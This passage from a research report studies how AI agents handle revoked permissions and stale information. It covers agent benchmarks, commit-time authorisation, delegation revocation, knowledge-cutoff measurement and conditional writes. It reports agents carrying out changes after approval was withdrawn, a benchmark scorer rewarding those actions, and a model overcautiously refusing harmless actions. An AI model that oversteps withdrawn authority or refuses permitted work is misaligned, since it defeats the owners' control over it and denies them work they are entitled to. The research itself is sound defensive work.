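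Some popular tools for building agents allow the same fault. LangChain's approval step and the OpenHands toolkit both carry out an approved call without rechecking the approval or the outside world. Santos-Grueiro ran LangChain with five models and had an owner change something while calls were waiting for approval. In the 23 runs that reached this point, LangChain carried out all 28 of the agents' pending changes without valid authority. The model had no turn between the owner's change and the agent's action, so even a very cautious model could not have prevented the action.

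In another case, nobody intervened. Each model sent two updates to the same ticket in a single message, and both updates were approved for version 7 of the ticket. The first update created version 8, so the second was no longer approved, but LangChain carried it out anyway. Whether this was wrong depends on the policy. Santos-Grueiro's policy ties each approval to a version, but a person who approves two updates together probably wants both.

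### What agents do after a permission ends

An agent might recheck a permission even if the software doesn't. Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents do this, using 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a record or service. The instructions allowed the change only while the owner's approval and the conditions it depended on still held. After the agent had begun to prepare the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The agent received either a factual notice, a tool for checking the current status, or neither.

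Each model did every task with two different changes, which makes 36 runs per condition. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete and the action unauthorised. The second column covers only runs where the agent had no signal but could have discovered the change.

| Model | No signal | No signal, change discoverable | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
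|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 13 of 14 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 11 of 14 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 6 of 11 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's API refused many of its runs under a rule against cyber misuse that also blocks some harmless security work. The remaining runs are a selected group, so small differences between Fable and the other models mean little.

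The first column makes the agents look worse than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs, an agent that finished the task acted without authority but couldn't have known it, because its ordinary tools didn't show whether an approval still stood or whether someone had cancelled its part of the work. The other 14 runs are a fairer test, because the agent could have discovered the change by reading the record again. The four models with complete results still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those runs.

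Notifying the agent that a permission had been withdrawn worked much better than giving it a tool to check the permission's status. The notice almost eliminated unauthorised completions for GPT, Sonnet and Fable. The status tool helped mainly GPT, the only model that used it regularly. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the notice could not arrive in time because the model had sent the change in the same step as the preparation.

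The tasks were artificial, each model did them only once per condition, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The instructions also stated the rule explicitly, which instructions in many real deployments don't. The results are more useful for comparing the three conditions than for estimating how often agents exceed their authority at work.

Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In a separate study, Santos-Grueiro showed the models a record and a validation result and allowed them only to commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 actions that the environment had marked as invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only four, but it also refused all 54 harmless actions pending another check, which the study didn't allow.

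### Full marks for an unauthorised action

Ordinary benchmarks don't record this. In τ-bench, an agent serves a shop's customers, and the scorer compares the final database with the expected one. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (changing an address, returning goods and cancelling an order) and added a permission that the account's owner could revoke. The customer conversations, tools and scorer stayed the same.

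When the owner revoked the permission immediately before the agent's first change, GPT, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma made the change in all 12 of their runs. The scorer gave every run full credit because the database ended up as expected. Qwen rarely finished these tasks, but it also received full credit for one unauthorised change. When a status query showed the revocation, none of the four stronger models made the change, and the scorer counts that as a failure.

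τ-bench never included revocable permissions, so this isn't a mistake in its original scores. But a developer who trains or selects agents with such a scorer would reward the ones that carry on. Santos-Grueiro recommends reporting authorisation beside task success.

### Checking authority at the commit point

A permission can end after the agent last checks it, so the decisive check has to happen at the commit point, the last moment when a system can still prevent an action's lasting effect. Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorisation. It uses five kinds of evidence, shown here for the website.

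| Evidence | What must hold at the commit point | Website example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled has permitted this exact action and hasn't withdrawn the permission | The manager's approval still stands |
| Premises | The facts behind the permission still hold | The live site is still the version that the manager wanted to replace |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete | The final tests have finished |
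| Binding | The request matches the permitted action | The files and the server are the ones in the approval |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the part of the work that makes the request | The coordinating agent hasn't stopped this worker |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, while the other three are optional. The version check in the website example covers premises and binding but not the grant.

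It isn't enough for each kind of evidence to be current on its own. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for an update when a ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for the new version and later withdraws it, but never withdraws approval 3.

| Evidence presented | Is the approval still in force? | Did the manager give it for the current version? |
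|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, for version 8 |
| A mixture of the two | Yes, according to approval 3 | Yes, according to approval 4 |

Software that asks only whether some approval is in force, and whether some approval matches version 8, will accept the mixture. Both pieces of evidence are genuine, but no approval in force covers the ticket as it now stands. The five kinds of evidence therefore have to belong to one justification. In symbols, a justification J consists of a grant g, premises P, dependencies O, a binding b and eligibility e:

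valid(J) = live(g) ∧ current(P) ∧ ready(O) ∧ bound(b) ∧ eligible(e) ∧ coherent(J)

The action may go ahead if and only if ∃J: valid(J)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∃J means there is at least one such J. Coherent(J) means every piece of evidence carries J's identifier, which rules out the mixture. The full definition also requires each piece to come from a trusted issuer. One valid justification is enough, so if two managers have each approved the action and one withdraws her approval, the other's still counts. Santos-Grueiro found mixtures like this only in constructed cases, and none of the 17 advisories describes one.

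Santos-Grueiro's program CommitGate applies the rule in four steps:

1. The agent submits the exact action together with the identifiers of one or more justifications. It can pass these identifiers on, but it can't create or alter the evidence.
2. Trusted software collects signed evidence from its owners, such as the approval service and the ticket service.
3. CommitGate examines the justifications in order and selects the first complete and valid one. If there is none, it refuses the action.
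4. The service that makes the change checks again, in the same indivisible operation as the change itself. A withdrawal therefore takes effect either before the check, which then fails, or after the change.

In a trial with real coding work, GPT, Sonnet and Fable ran on OpenHands and repaired old bugs in a Python library, then tried to publish the results. The owner withdrew approval for publication after the agents had read it. When the release service checked only the files, all 12 revoked publications went through, and all of them passed the software tests. When it also checked the approval, none went through. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent then published to a separate test server that it had permission to use, and in the other it stopped. The instructions had named the test server as the alternative, so the agents didn't have to find it themselves.

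A policy can also be too strict. In the LangChain trials, each approval depended on the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read caused three or four refusals per model. In another test, any change in the service invalidated every approval, and the software refused all nine actions that should have gone through.

### When the approval and the data are in different services

The fourth step is simple if one database holds both the approvals and the data, because it can lock them together. But if different companies run the approval and ticket services, neither can lock the other's records. Santos-Grueiro compared several ways of handling this in a test where the owner withdrew an approval but the ticket didn't change. Each method gave the same result in all 15 runs.

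| What the software checks | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check | Another approval still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Carried out | Carried out | Carried out |
| The ticket's version | Carried out | Carried out | Carried out |
| Both services, without coordination | Refused | Carried out | Carried out |
| A reservation | Refused | Refused | Carried out |

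A reservation is a short-lived permission that the approval service issues for one exact action on one version of the ticket. It contains an expiry time and a number that works only once. The ticket service checks the reservation and uses it up in the same operation as the change, so it doesn't need to contact the approval service again.

The disadvantage is that a reservation can outlive the approval behind it. If it lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the ticket service may still accept it up to

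τ + 2ε

after issue. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a manager who withdraws an approval just after the service issues the reservation could see the action go ahead 10.002 seconds after issue. In the trial in the table, every withdrawal came before the service issued the reservation, so the results don't show what happens in this window. Stopping the action immediately would require reservations that the approval service can cancel, or direct coordination between the two services.

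A shorter reservation leaves less time for an agent to act on a withdrawn permission, but it can make valid actions fail. When 16 clients worked on separate tickets in the cloud, 95.5% of the actions finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. When all 16 tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded each time because the first change gave the ticket a new version. This happened however long the reservation lasted.

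Santos-Grueiro proved the main guarantee in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Every action has at least one complete, valid justification when the service commits it, whatever withdrawals, edits and cancellations came before. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through the service, that the check and the change are indivisible, and that the policy lists every fact that matters. If the issuers are also honest and never reuse an identifier, the grant is also guaranteed to have been given for the current version of the data. The two prototypes that use reservations don't meet this last condition, so they have only the weaker guarantee. The proof covers a model of the design, not the programs used in the tests.

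CommitGate was only slightly slower than a simpler program given the same evidence, taking 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit an action. The whole process, including the reservation, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, on average less than a millisecond longer than with the simpler program. The simpler program also used reservations, so the comparison measures the delay added by CommitGate's general design, not the full delay from checking permissions.

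### Permissions that an agent has passed on

An agent may hand part of its task and authority to other agents, so withdrawing its permission has to affect them too. *DelegateGuard* (2026) warns that cancelling a coordinating agent can otherwise leave "stale workers running". To address this, *AgentCap* (2026) checks the whole chain, from the last agent back to the original source, each time an agent uses its permission, and never relies on a stored result.

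A chain is too simple a model of delegation if several agents can authorise the same agent. Suppose a planning agent and a billing agent have each authorised a payments agent, which has authorised an agent at a bank. The company then withdraws the planning agent's delegation to the payments agent. Software that cancels everything further down the chain would stop the payments agent and the bank's agent, although both still have authority through the billing agent.

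A company can also revoke too few permissions. If the planning agent alone had authorised the payments agent, both the payments agent and the bank's agent should lose their authority. But a company that can revoke permissions only in its own systems would leave the bank's agent authorised.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority. Let G be the network of delegations, e the delegation that someone withdraws, and reach(G) the set of agents connected to an original source of authority. The agents that should lose their authority are

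reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The symbol \ means "without", so these are the agents that had a connection before the withdrawal and have none after it. When the company withdraws several delegations together, the software has to remove all of them from the network before it looks for agents that have lost their connection. If the company withdraws both delegations to the payments agent and the software assesses each one separately, the agent will still be connected through the other delegation each time, and the software will revoke nothing.

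In tests with the LangGraph framework, 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input contained an agent with more than one authoriser, so the problem isn't merely theoretical. The rule applies only where any one authoriser is enough, so a payment that needs two signatures requires a different rule. Liu and colleagues also leave open how news of a withdrawal reaches every agent.

When one agent's permission is revoked, deciding whether other agents may continue requires a record of who granted each permission, as well as who holds it now. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two companies in which the same agents have the same permissions, so a record of current permissions looks identical for both. Each company then revokes a manager agent's permission. In the first, a second agent had its authority only through that manager and must stop. In the second, that agent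 also had a separate grant from the company and may continue.

The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the number of agents. Choi and colleagues prove that, for N agents, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different states can agree on every current connection and still require different answers later. With five agents, this is 1,024 states. Ten bits would be enough to tell them apart, so the difficulty is knowing which details to keep, not finding space to store them.

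Withdrawn permissions are a particular risk for agents that condense their histories into notes. In a test with paired cases, GPT-5.6 got both cases right in 30 of 32 pairs when it had the full history. With a short extract it got no pairs right, because the extracts for the two cases were identical. Two smaller models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, kept their own notes as events arrived and got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right. With an exact list of permission grants, which would have fitted in the same space as the notes, they got 94 and 88.

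Models don't need to work out which permissions still apply if a reliable system can provide that information. Four open-weight models got 15 or 16 of 16 pairs right when a trusted lookup gave them the answer. Software can also block an unauthorised action even if the model attempts it. In two sets of 128 trials, a Qwen model made eight unauthorised attempts. All eight took effect when the check was only advisory, and none did when the software enforced it.

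### Stopping work that is already under way

A long task can continue after the agent that started it has stopped. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that, in some configurations of each, an action could still take effect after the framework had acknowledged a cancellation. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs of a successful stop aren't enough.

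| What the operator observes | What may still be active |
|---|---|
| The system acknowledges the cancellation | Work in progress, tasks handed to other agents and actions ready to take effect |
| The agent's process has ended | Remote tasks, credentials, scheduled jobs and queued messages |
| The access token no longer works | Credentials made from it and requests that a service has already accepted |
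| One service reports that it has no work left | Messages on their way to another service |

An operator may see several signs that an agent has stopped and still be wrong. In Zhu and Wang's example, the controller receives a successful response to its cancellation request, revokes the token and detects that the process has ended. But a queue has already accepted a message, and a worker elsewhere can still act on it.

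Their proposal, published in September 2026, has five parts:

1. A central record retires the permission. From then on, nobody can issue new authority under it or pass it on.
2. Each service installs a fence, a rule that rejects any later action that relies on the retired permission.
3. Each service accounts for everything that could still use the permission, including tasks, credentials, timers and messages. Every message between services has its own number, so the software can match it with its outcome.
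4. Work that also has an independent source of authority may continue, but only after a fresh decision has moved that exact operation to the other source. In the payments example, the agent can't simply finish the planning agent's payments on the billing agent's authority.
5. A verifier combines the reports and returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the permission can no longer cause a new protected action, "not quiescent" means that something is known to remain, and "indeterminate" means that evidence is missing.

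The first two parts don't happen at the same moment, so a service may accept an action after the central record has retired the permission but before its own fence is in place. The proposal allows this, as long as the service later supplies an exact receipt. An action can therefore still go through after the operator presses stop. The proposal guarantees only that, once the verifier has returned "quiescent", every action accepted before a fence was in place is on record and no listed service will accept another under the old permission.

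The guarantee covers only the services and routes on the operator's list, and it depends on their fences and records being reliable. It doesn't mean that all work has stopped, that the task is complete or that anyone has reversed earlier actions. If a service can neither report what it is still doing nor block old permissions, the verdict has to be "indeterminate", because the service could look the same from outside whether or not it still had an action pending. Waiting longer doesn't change the verdict to a success, so an operator with one such supplier may never get a certificate.

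Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 prepared cases, all of which produced the results they had specified. When they only cancelled the task, the late action still took effect in both cases. When they retired the permission but installed no fence, it took effect in the one case they tried. When they retired the permission and installed the fence, the service rejected the action in both cases. The tests show that the fence stops the action, but they involved no outside services, so they don't show that a real cloud provider could supply the necessary evidence.

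### What revocation cannot recall

How much withdrawing a permission can still prevent depends on how far the agent's action has progressed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for limiting what agents can do, distinguishes several stages of an action.

| Stage when someone withdraws the permission | What is still possible |
|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read the data | Block the reading |
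| The agent has stored the data | Restrict how it uses and shares them |
| The agent has sent a request to a service | Ask the service to stop it, since revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel the request |
| A recipient has the information | Nothing that brings it back |

Some actions can be reversed by a further action, such as refunding a payment or taking down a web page. The reversal needs separate authorization, and it doesn't remove copies people made in the meantime. In the website example, the manager could order the old version restored, but visitors may already have read the page the legal department objected to.

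A request whose outcome nobody knows is harder to deal with. Suppose a user allows an agent to buy one laptop. The agent sends the order, the shop's server doesn't answer in time, and the user then withdraws permission. The withdrawal prevents a second attempt, but the first may have succeeded. Zhou and Zhang advise keeping a record of the request and treating the laptop as possibly bought until the shop confirms what happened. If the system instead treats the timeout as a failure, and the user later allows another agent to buy the laptop, the user may end up with two.

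## Telling people and models how current information is

When Santos-Grueiro's agents were told that a permission had ended, the strongest models almost always refrained from acting on it. Developers can try something similar with facts by attaching a date or a warning to the information an agent reads or gives its user. How much this helps depends on what the label contains and who reads it.

### Four dates and three readers

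Suppose a travel company's agent relies on a stored rule that tourists from a certain country don't need a visa. In September 2026, a customer asks the agent to book a trip for October. A label showing how current the rule is can be used differently by the customer, the model and the software that submits the booking.

| Label | Customer | Model | Booking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff: June 2026 | Ask for a source if the rule may have changed since | Search instead of relying on memory | Very little, because it can't tell which claims come from memory |
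| Document date: 3 March 2025 | Look for a newer version | Prefer the newer of two documents | Sort by date or reject anything too old |
| Last verified: 1 September 2026 | Decide whether that is recent enough | Weigh the risk of a change since then | Calculate the age and request another check |
| End of validity: 30 September 2026 | See that the rule doesn't cover October | Compare two dates | Hold the booking until someone confirms the new rule |

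The reader can learn that the rule won't apply to this trip only from the date the rule expires. The other dates help readers who already have some reason to doubt the rule, and the training cutoff takes the most work to interpret.

In an example from *LLMLagBench*, Llama 3.1 70B was asked indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. It relied on less protective American standards and didn't mention that the EU had adopted 15 as a limit in February 2024. Meta gives December 2023 as the model's cutoff, but that date would have helped a factory doctor only if the doctor suspected that the limit had changed. The model declined to answer 86% of the benchmark's questions about events after its knowledge ended, but it didn't warn that the lead standards it knew might have been replaced.

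### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

A cutoff date also has to be right. LLMLagBench estimates it from outside, without access to the training data:

1. The researchers gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, and a language model turned them into about 8,400 questions.
2. People checked these and kept 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict, about seven for each week. One asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.
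3. Each model answers without searching and may reply "I don't know". Another model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points.
4. An algorithm called PELT puts the scores in date order and looks for the points at which their average changes.

PELT divides the scores into segments and chooses the division with the lowest cost. In a common version, the cost is

Σₖ Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳₖ)² + βm

where yᵢ is a score in segment k, ȳₖ is that segment's average, m is the number of changes and β is a penalty for each change. Take eight scores, 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 1, and a penalty of 2. With no change, the average is 1 and the cost is 6. With a change after the fourth score, the averages are 1.75 and 0.25, and the cost is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. Any further change could save at most 1.5 and would add 2, so the algorithm reports a single drop.

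The table compares what developers declared, what the models answered when asked for their own cutoff, and what the benchmark detected.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
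| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Developers had declared a cutoff date for 23 of the 35 models. The last detected drop came before that date for 17 of them (at least seven months before for seven), in the same month for three, and later for three. Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor substitute for the developer's date, since the answer was earlier than that date for 17 of the 23 models and later for none.

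The grading seems sound. On 500 questions, the grader's agreement with two people was 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Lucky guesses also have little effect on the result. One model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, and the algorithm still found the boundary.

The interpretation of the drops is less certain. Seven models from six companies have a drop on the same date, 26 February 2023, and four others have one a week earlier. The researchers suggest that early drops mark separate phases of training, but six companies are unlikely to have ended a phase in the same week. Harder questions after that date, or less news text on the web, would explain the coincidence better. Small models also tend to get earlier dates than large ones from the same family, as with the two Gemma models, which may reflect weaker recall rather than older data. And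 if a developer trains a model to refuse questions about events after a certain date, the benchmark can't easily distinguish refusals from missing knowledge. The last drop is useful evidence of where a large model's knowledge ends, but it isn't precise to the month.

### Knowledge that thins out before the cutoff

A single date suggests that a model knows everything up to that day and nothing afterwards. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured a more gradual decline, using 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. They fitted a curve with three parts to each model's monthly accuracy A(t):

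- A(t) = H up to month S
- A(t) = H − (H − L)(t − S)/(B − S) between S and B
- A(t) = L from month B onwards

Accuracy stays high, declines steadily, and then stays low. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the decline began in October 2025 and ended in June 2026, so about half of it had happened by February. Anthropic gives June 2026 as this model's cutoff.

Developers' dates for recent models compare as follows with B, the month in which the decline ends.

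| Model | Developer's knowledge cutoff | End of the measured decline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 for some domains | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None found | March 2026 |

Li and colleagues describe the declared cutoffs for Claude and Gemini as closely aligned with their measurements. This agreement offers limited reassurance about safety, because the measured boundary, B, is the first month in which accuracy is low. Anthropic defines its "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, but its accuracy on these questions fell from 37.0% in January to 27.2% in February,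 and guessing would give 25%. The test is hard, and Haiku 4.5 did poorly even for earlier months. Resampling the questions also moved its boundary anywhere from July 2024 to April 2025. The result still shows that a declared cutoff can fall in a month the model already knows little about.

The decline also ends at different times for different subjects. For Haiku 5.5, it ended in March 2026 for market movements, June for industries and August for economic and policy news. August is later than Anthropic's declared training cutoff, so the model may have inferred some of those answers from earlier trends. Google's note about Gemini matters more in practice, because a developer who reads only the main date and works in one of the excepted domains will overestimate Gemini's knowledge by 14 months.

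OpenAI's dates err in the other direction, since both GPT models had some knowledge from after their declared cutoffs. This can spoil tests of forecasting, because the outcome a model is supposed to predict may already be in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) therefore recommends the release date as the safe limit. An agent's operator instead needs the last date at which the model's knowledge is still dense. Setting that date too early causes some unnecessary searches, while setting it too late lets outdated knowledge pass as current. No single date can serve both purposes, so developers would do better to publish the dates when a model's knowledge starts to thin out and when it ends, by subject if possible.

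### What developers publish and what the law requires

Anthropic already distinguishes a model's reliable knowledge cutoff from the date its training data ends, but its readers don't always see the same date. For Haiku 4.5, the developer documentation gives the reliable cutoff, February 2025, while the help page for ordinary users gives the end of the training data, July 2025. A user who relies on the help page will trust the model on five more months of events than a developer would. The two dates may coincide for the newest models, as they do for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Models overview* refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub for both cutoffs, but the hub's training-data entries for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 describe the kinds of data without giving a date (Anthropic, 2026).

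Legislators have asked for a third date, the date of collection. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the period in which they collected it and whether they are still collecting it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for this summary includes the latest date of data collection.

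A collection date is easy to verify from a company's records but reveals little about how current the data is. A page collected in August may have last been edited five years earlier. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 and a latest collection date of 6 August for some of the data, while Li and colleagues found that the decline ended in June. Someone who mistook the collection date for the cutoff would assume the model has three more months of knowledge than OpenAI claims. Neither law requires developers to measure what a model knows, and neither summary covers the documents, memories and tool results that an agent picks up after training.

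### Labels that software can read

Standards for documents and tool results define more precise labels. Under the web caching standard by Fielding and colleagues, a server can send a last-modified time and an expiry time, and a cache adds the response's age. None of these labels shows when the content will stop being true, and a missing age label doesn't prove that a response came straight from the original site.

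If a server gives no expiry time, a cache may estimate one from the last modification. A typical choice is

lifetime = 0.1 × time since the last modification

The cache therefore treats a page that nobody has edited for ten years as fresh for another year. This works tolerably for pictures and company histories. But a regulator may publish a new dose limit at a different address and leave the old page untouched. The cache then treats the old page as fresh for longer because it has gone so long without an edit.

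Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) defines an optional `lastModified` label for documents that reach an agent through the protocol. Client software can display this date or use it to sort documents by recency. The date doesn't reliably show whether a document is still current. Correcting a spelling mistake makes an obsolete rule look new, while the repeal of a rule may leave its date unchanged.

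Since its July revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) has also required a time-to-live on lists of tools and on the contents of documents. The requirement doesn't cover the results of tool calls, although these include the prices, balances and stock levels that agents most often act on. The required values may also be uninformative. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the standard's Python toolkit sets every time-to-live to zero unless a developer changes it. This default is cautious, but it gives a list that changes once a year the same value as one that changes every minute. Clients can also ignore the time-to-live.

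Legislation databases come closest to recording a full validity interval. The European Legislation Identifier, a shared vocabulary for describing laws online, has separate fields for the dates a law enters into force and ceases to be in force. The British government's legislation.gov.uk shows many laws as they stood on a chosen day, and displays a warning when its editors haven't yet incorporated known amendments. The warning is unusually useful because it applies to a particular text and identifies what is missing. But law is a favourable case, because parliaments announce their changes and officials record them. Nobody keeps a similar register for a company's wiki or a user's habits.

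### Does disclosure make agents safer?

The case for labels is mainly practical. A date takes up only a few bytes, and the person who writes a document often knows how long it will stay accurate. A publisher can start adding labels without approval from a central authority and without waiting for other publishers. Labels also help investigators see what information an agent had when an accident happened.

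Critics can reply that people ignore warnings. There is little direct evidence on whether people act on a cutoff notice, but a general notice gives them good reason not to. Suppose 3% of an assistant's answers are stale and every answer carries the words "this may be out of date". A conscientious user would have to check about 33 answers to find one stale one. Now suppose that the notice appears only when a record has expired or nobody has verified it recently, and that this covers 80% of the stale answers and 5% of the current ones. The probability that an answer with a notice is stale is

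0.03 × 0.8 / (0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.05) ≈ 0.33

One check in three now finds a mistake, which makes checking worthwhile. But a fifth of the stale answers carry no notice, and users may trust those more than before.

HTTP once had a Warning header, which a cache could use to report, among other things, that a response was stale. Fielding and colleagues dropped it because it was "not widely generated or surfaced to users". A label can therefore exist in a standard for years without any effect if no one has a reason to produce or display it. Few people had the chance to see the warning, so this case isn't evidence that they ignored it.

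An agent could also issue the warnings itself, but current models are bad at judging their own knowledge. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra four-option questions from January to September 2026. When it had to choose an answer, it was right 53.8% of the time. When it could also choose "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time, and 98.4% of its remaining answers were right. If a model has learned a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 53.8% then implies that Astra had learned about 38% of the answers, roughly ten times the share of questions it answered when it could decline. This estimate is rough, since a model can also rule out unlikely options. Still, users would soon disregard an agent that expressed doubt so often.

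A more political objection is that disclosure shifts blame onto the customer. A travel company can print "entry rules may change" on every booking and then refuse a refund to a customer turned away at the border, even though its own records contained the date when the rule ended. This objection holds for vague warnings, but the company can't easily blame the customer if its log shows that the agent received "valid until 30 September" and booked October anyway. Regulators who want labels to protect people should therefore ask for dates on particular records rather than a general disclaimer.

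When an agent works alone, no person reads the label before the agent acts, but the model may. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, stating when the information stops being valid was nearly always enough for large models, but not for small ones.

Putting dates in a prompt can also make a model's answers worse. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested instructions that give a model both today's date and its knowledge cutoff. With some dates, Llama models scored at least 10 percentage points lower on ordinary tests, and 11% to 52% of their answers contained refusals or questions about the date. Many of these dates were absurd, such as the years 1342 and 3846. Four other kinds of model given both dates showed no significant loss. A correct date is probably harmless for most models, but developers should test the exact wording they plan to use.

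Software is the most dependable way to check a label, because it can compare two dates every time and doesn't start ignoring warnings after seeing many of them. In HTTP, a response can carry the instruction `must-revalidate`. Once that response expires, a cache must confirm it with the original site before reusing it, or return an error if it can't reach the site. The standard reserves this instruction for cases where a missed check could cause a malfunction, such as a financial transaction that silently fails to happen. The requirement applies only to caches, so an agent that has copied the text into its working context or notes can keep using it after it expires without violating the standard.

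## Whether currency checks can be enforced

To enforce currency, software outside the model has to run the check and block the action if the check fails. Telling a model to look things up or giving it a lookup tool doesn't enforce the check, because the model can ignore both. Only one of the five models in Santos-Grueiro's tests used its status tool regularly.

Common software for building agents leaves such checks to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found no built-in control over an agent's permissions in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, and partial control in the Model Context Protocol. They work for a company that sells such controls, but they cite a separate study that found something similar in some of the same products.

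A currency check is fully enforceable if it meets five conditions:

1. It asks a source that is entitled to say what is current.
2. The source gives a version, date or status that software can compare.
3. Every route to the action passes through the check.
4. The check and the action happen as one step, so nothing can change between them.
5. The software follows a fixed rule when the source doesn't answer.

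### Writing only if nothing has changed

The web has long had a mechanism that can meet all five. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, explained how to use it against the "lost update" problem, in which one person's edit overwrites another's (W3C, 1999).

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's record in order to correct the phone number. The server sends the record with a version label, `"v7"`, known as an ETag. While the agent works, a clerk enters the supplier's new bank account, which creates version 8. The agent then sends back the whole record, with the right phone number and the old bank account. An ordinary write would undo the clerk's change, and the next payment would go to the wrong account. A conditional write names the version that the agent read:

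`PUT /suppliers/81`
`If-Match: "v7"`

The server compares the label with the record's current version, finds that they differ, and refuses the update with the code 412 ("Precondition Failed"). If nobody had changed the record, the server would have saved the update and issued a new label. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) extends such conditions to deletions.

The protection depends on the server supporting `If-Match`. A server that doesn't may ignore the header and save the update, a problem engineers discussed in a February 2025 mailing-list exchange involving Glenn Strauss. A client can also omit the header, so GIG Cymru's *concurrency control*, from the Welsh health service's engineering handbook, requires servers to refuse any update without it.

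Currency checks are also harder to enforce because language models don't always copy version numbers correctly. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 proposed database changes from three small models and replayed them while another program altered the same records. When the check used the version number written by the model, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe change. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number matched the altered record. When the surrounding software supplied the number from its own records, no unsafe change got through.

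### Checking the reason instead of the version

A version check blocks an action after any change to the record, including harmless ones. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent is about to put a validated copy of some data into use. An auditor adds a note, which moves the copy from version 17 to version 18. A failed validation would change the version in the same way, but only the failure is a reason to stop. A condition check instead tests relevant facts, such as whether the copy has passed validation and whether policy allows its use.

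The researchers compared these checks on 16 kinds of operation, with another program changing something at the worst possible moment.

| What the software checks | Attempts that ended in an unsafe change | Harmless changes that led to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | 0% |
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| The record's version, as noted by the software | 0% | 80% |
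| The conditions that make the action safe | 0% | 0% |
| The same conditions, but with approval confirmed beforehand in another system | 9.1% | 0% |

In the last row, the check and the action are separate steps, and the 9.1% comes from changes timed to fall between them. When changes were timed at random, the figure never exceeded 0.5%.

The condition check depends on a list of conditions that someone has to write. When the researchers tested five hazards that their lists left out, such as an expired approval, the condition check let all five through. The version check stopped the three that changed the record itself but missed the two that changed a different table. In one of those two, another program began to use a file that the agent was about to delete. The researchers solved that case by making both programs lock the file's record before proceeding. A developer who isn't sure that the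 list of conditions is complete may therefore prefer the version check, despite its extra refusals.

A refusal should also include the reason, because blocked agents often try again. Models repeated the unsafe action after 48.2% of refusals when they learned only that the version had changed and received a possibly outdated copy of the record. That fell to 1.6% when they learned which condition had failed and its current value.

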